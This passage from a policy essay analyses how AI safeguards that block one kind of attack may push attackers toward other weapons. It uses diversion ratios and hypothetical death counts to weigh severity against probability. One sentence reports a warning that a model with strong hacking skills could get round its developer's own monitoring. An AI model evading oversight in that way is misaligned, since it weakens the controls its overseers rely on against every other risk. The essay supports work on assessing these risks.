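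Following Brobst's advice to consider probability as well as magnitude would bring AI companies closer to this practice. But his evidence doesn't fully support his demand for roughly equal importance, because he doesn't compare what an extra hour of testing would achieve for each kind of weapon. That would depend on how much each model helps a bomber, which companies have had little reason to measure.

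### When a blocked attacker tries something else

None of the frameworks in the table explains how to estimate displacement, the movement of attackers from one kind of attack to another. OpenAI keeps a separate threat model for each area it tracks, and its newer document sets risk levels separately for each category. The EU code has developers work out scenarios for each risk they identify. The *National Risk Register* scores each scenario individually, although it notes that one disaster can set off others.

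OpenAI does consider two related effects. It warns that a model with strong hacking skills could get round the company's own monitoring and so weaken its defences against every other risk. It also allows itself to adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection, because users could switch to that model. The company therefore already recognises that people it refuses to help might move to another model, but they might also move to another weapon.

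To see what a model loses by ignoring this, let R be the expected deaths from one attempt with a given weapon (its chance of success times the deaths from a success). Let d be the share of blocked attackers who move to a particular alternative. The deaths prevented by blocking one attempt with weapon i are then

Rᵢ − (dᵢ₁R₁ + dᵢ₂R₂ + …)

with one term in the brackets for each alternative. Economists who study company mergers call d the diversion ratio. For them, it is the share of a product's lost customers who buy a particular rival product.

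In the market bombing example, each attempt has a 50% chance of killing four people, so R is 2. Suppose better safeguards block 10 of the year's 20 attempts. Five of the blocked attackers then try a shooting, which kills 1.6 people per attempt on average. One in a thousand blocked attackers turns to the virus, for which R is 1,000.

| Effect of blocking ten bombings | Change in expected deaths |
|---|---|
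| Ten fewer bombings | −20 |
| Five more shootings | +8 |
| 0.01 more attempts to release a virus | +10 |
| Total | −2 |

A model that counted only bombings would estimate that the safeguards save 20 lives a year, ten times the real figure. If slightly more than one in a thousand of the attackers turned to the virus, the safeguards would cause more deaths than they prevented. People who want to bomb a market rarely seem to see an epidemic as an alternative, and past attackers mostly switched to methods close to what they already knew. Still, it would be very hard to detect a shift by so small a share of attackers.

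The same arithmetic supports the severity-first approach if the figures are even roughly right. Blocking one attempt to release the virus prevents 1,000 expected deaths. If the attacker bombs a market instead, the expected toll is two deaths, so displacement from viruses to bombs would hardly matter. The argument fails only if an attempt to release the virus has less than a 1 in 500,000 chance of succeeding, assuming a success kills a million people. Below that, a bombing attempt would be expected to kill more people, and Binder's argument against pushing plotters toward bombs would apply.

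Displacement can also happen within informational attacks. If AI finds and fixes most of the flaws in a company's software, criminals may switch from attacking the software to deceiving its employees. The company's cyber risk would seem to fall while its risk from deception rose, and people using a framework that assigns the two risks to different teams might count this as a success.

### What a model with substitution would have to measure

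Diversion ratios are the most obvious omission, though the historical record gives rough values for a few. Sandler's figures for metal detectors imply about 1.3 extra hostage-takings and assassinations for each hijacking prevented. The ratio can exceed one because attackers who switch to an easier method can attack more often. Binder's data on abandoned CBRN plots give a ratio of about 0.4 later conventional plots per abandoned plot, although investigators may never have learned what many of the plotters did next.

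AI companies could collect better data by tracking what users ask after a model refuses to discuss explosives. If many users then ask about guns, that suggests displacement toward guns. If they rephrase the original question, the refusal has only delayed them. Most people who ask such things will never attack anyone, so the resulting ratios would apply to questions, not attacks. The data also would not include what users ask after switching to another company's model or a private open-weight one.

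A useful model would also need R for each weapon with and without AI. Researchers could give similar groups of people harmless stand-ins for different kinds of attack, such as a cyber range, a safe laboratory task and a planning exercise for a complicated but lawful event, and measure how much the same AI system helped with each. The scores would be in different units, so researchers would have to convert them into chances of success by judging how closely each stand-in resembled the real thing. This judgment is likely to be the weakest step.

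The ratios would also differ between attackers, so an average would not describe any of them. An extortionist who can no longer hack may turn to fraud, a militia short of explosives may buy drones, and a state may do nothing because it never depended on a chatbot. AI might also shorten the time it takes to learn a new method from months to days, so a ratio from the 1970s, or even from 2024, could be too low.

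With so much unknown, an analyst could start by calculating how high a diversion ratio would have to be to reverse a decision. If half of the attackers blocked by the safeguards against market bombings take up shooting, the decision to adopt the safeguards would reverse if about one attacker in 800 turned to biology. Officials who think the true figure is far lower can go ahead without estimating it precisely. Even if every blocked attacker took up shooting, the safeguards would save four lives a year.
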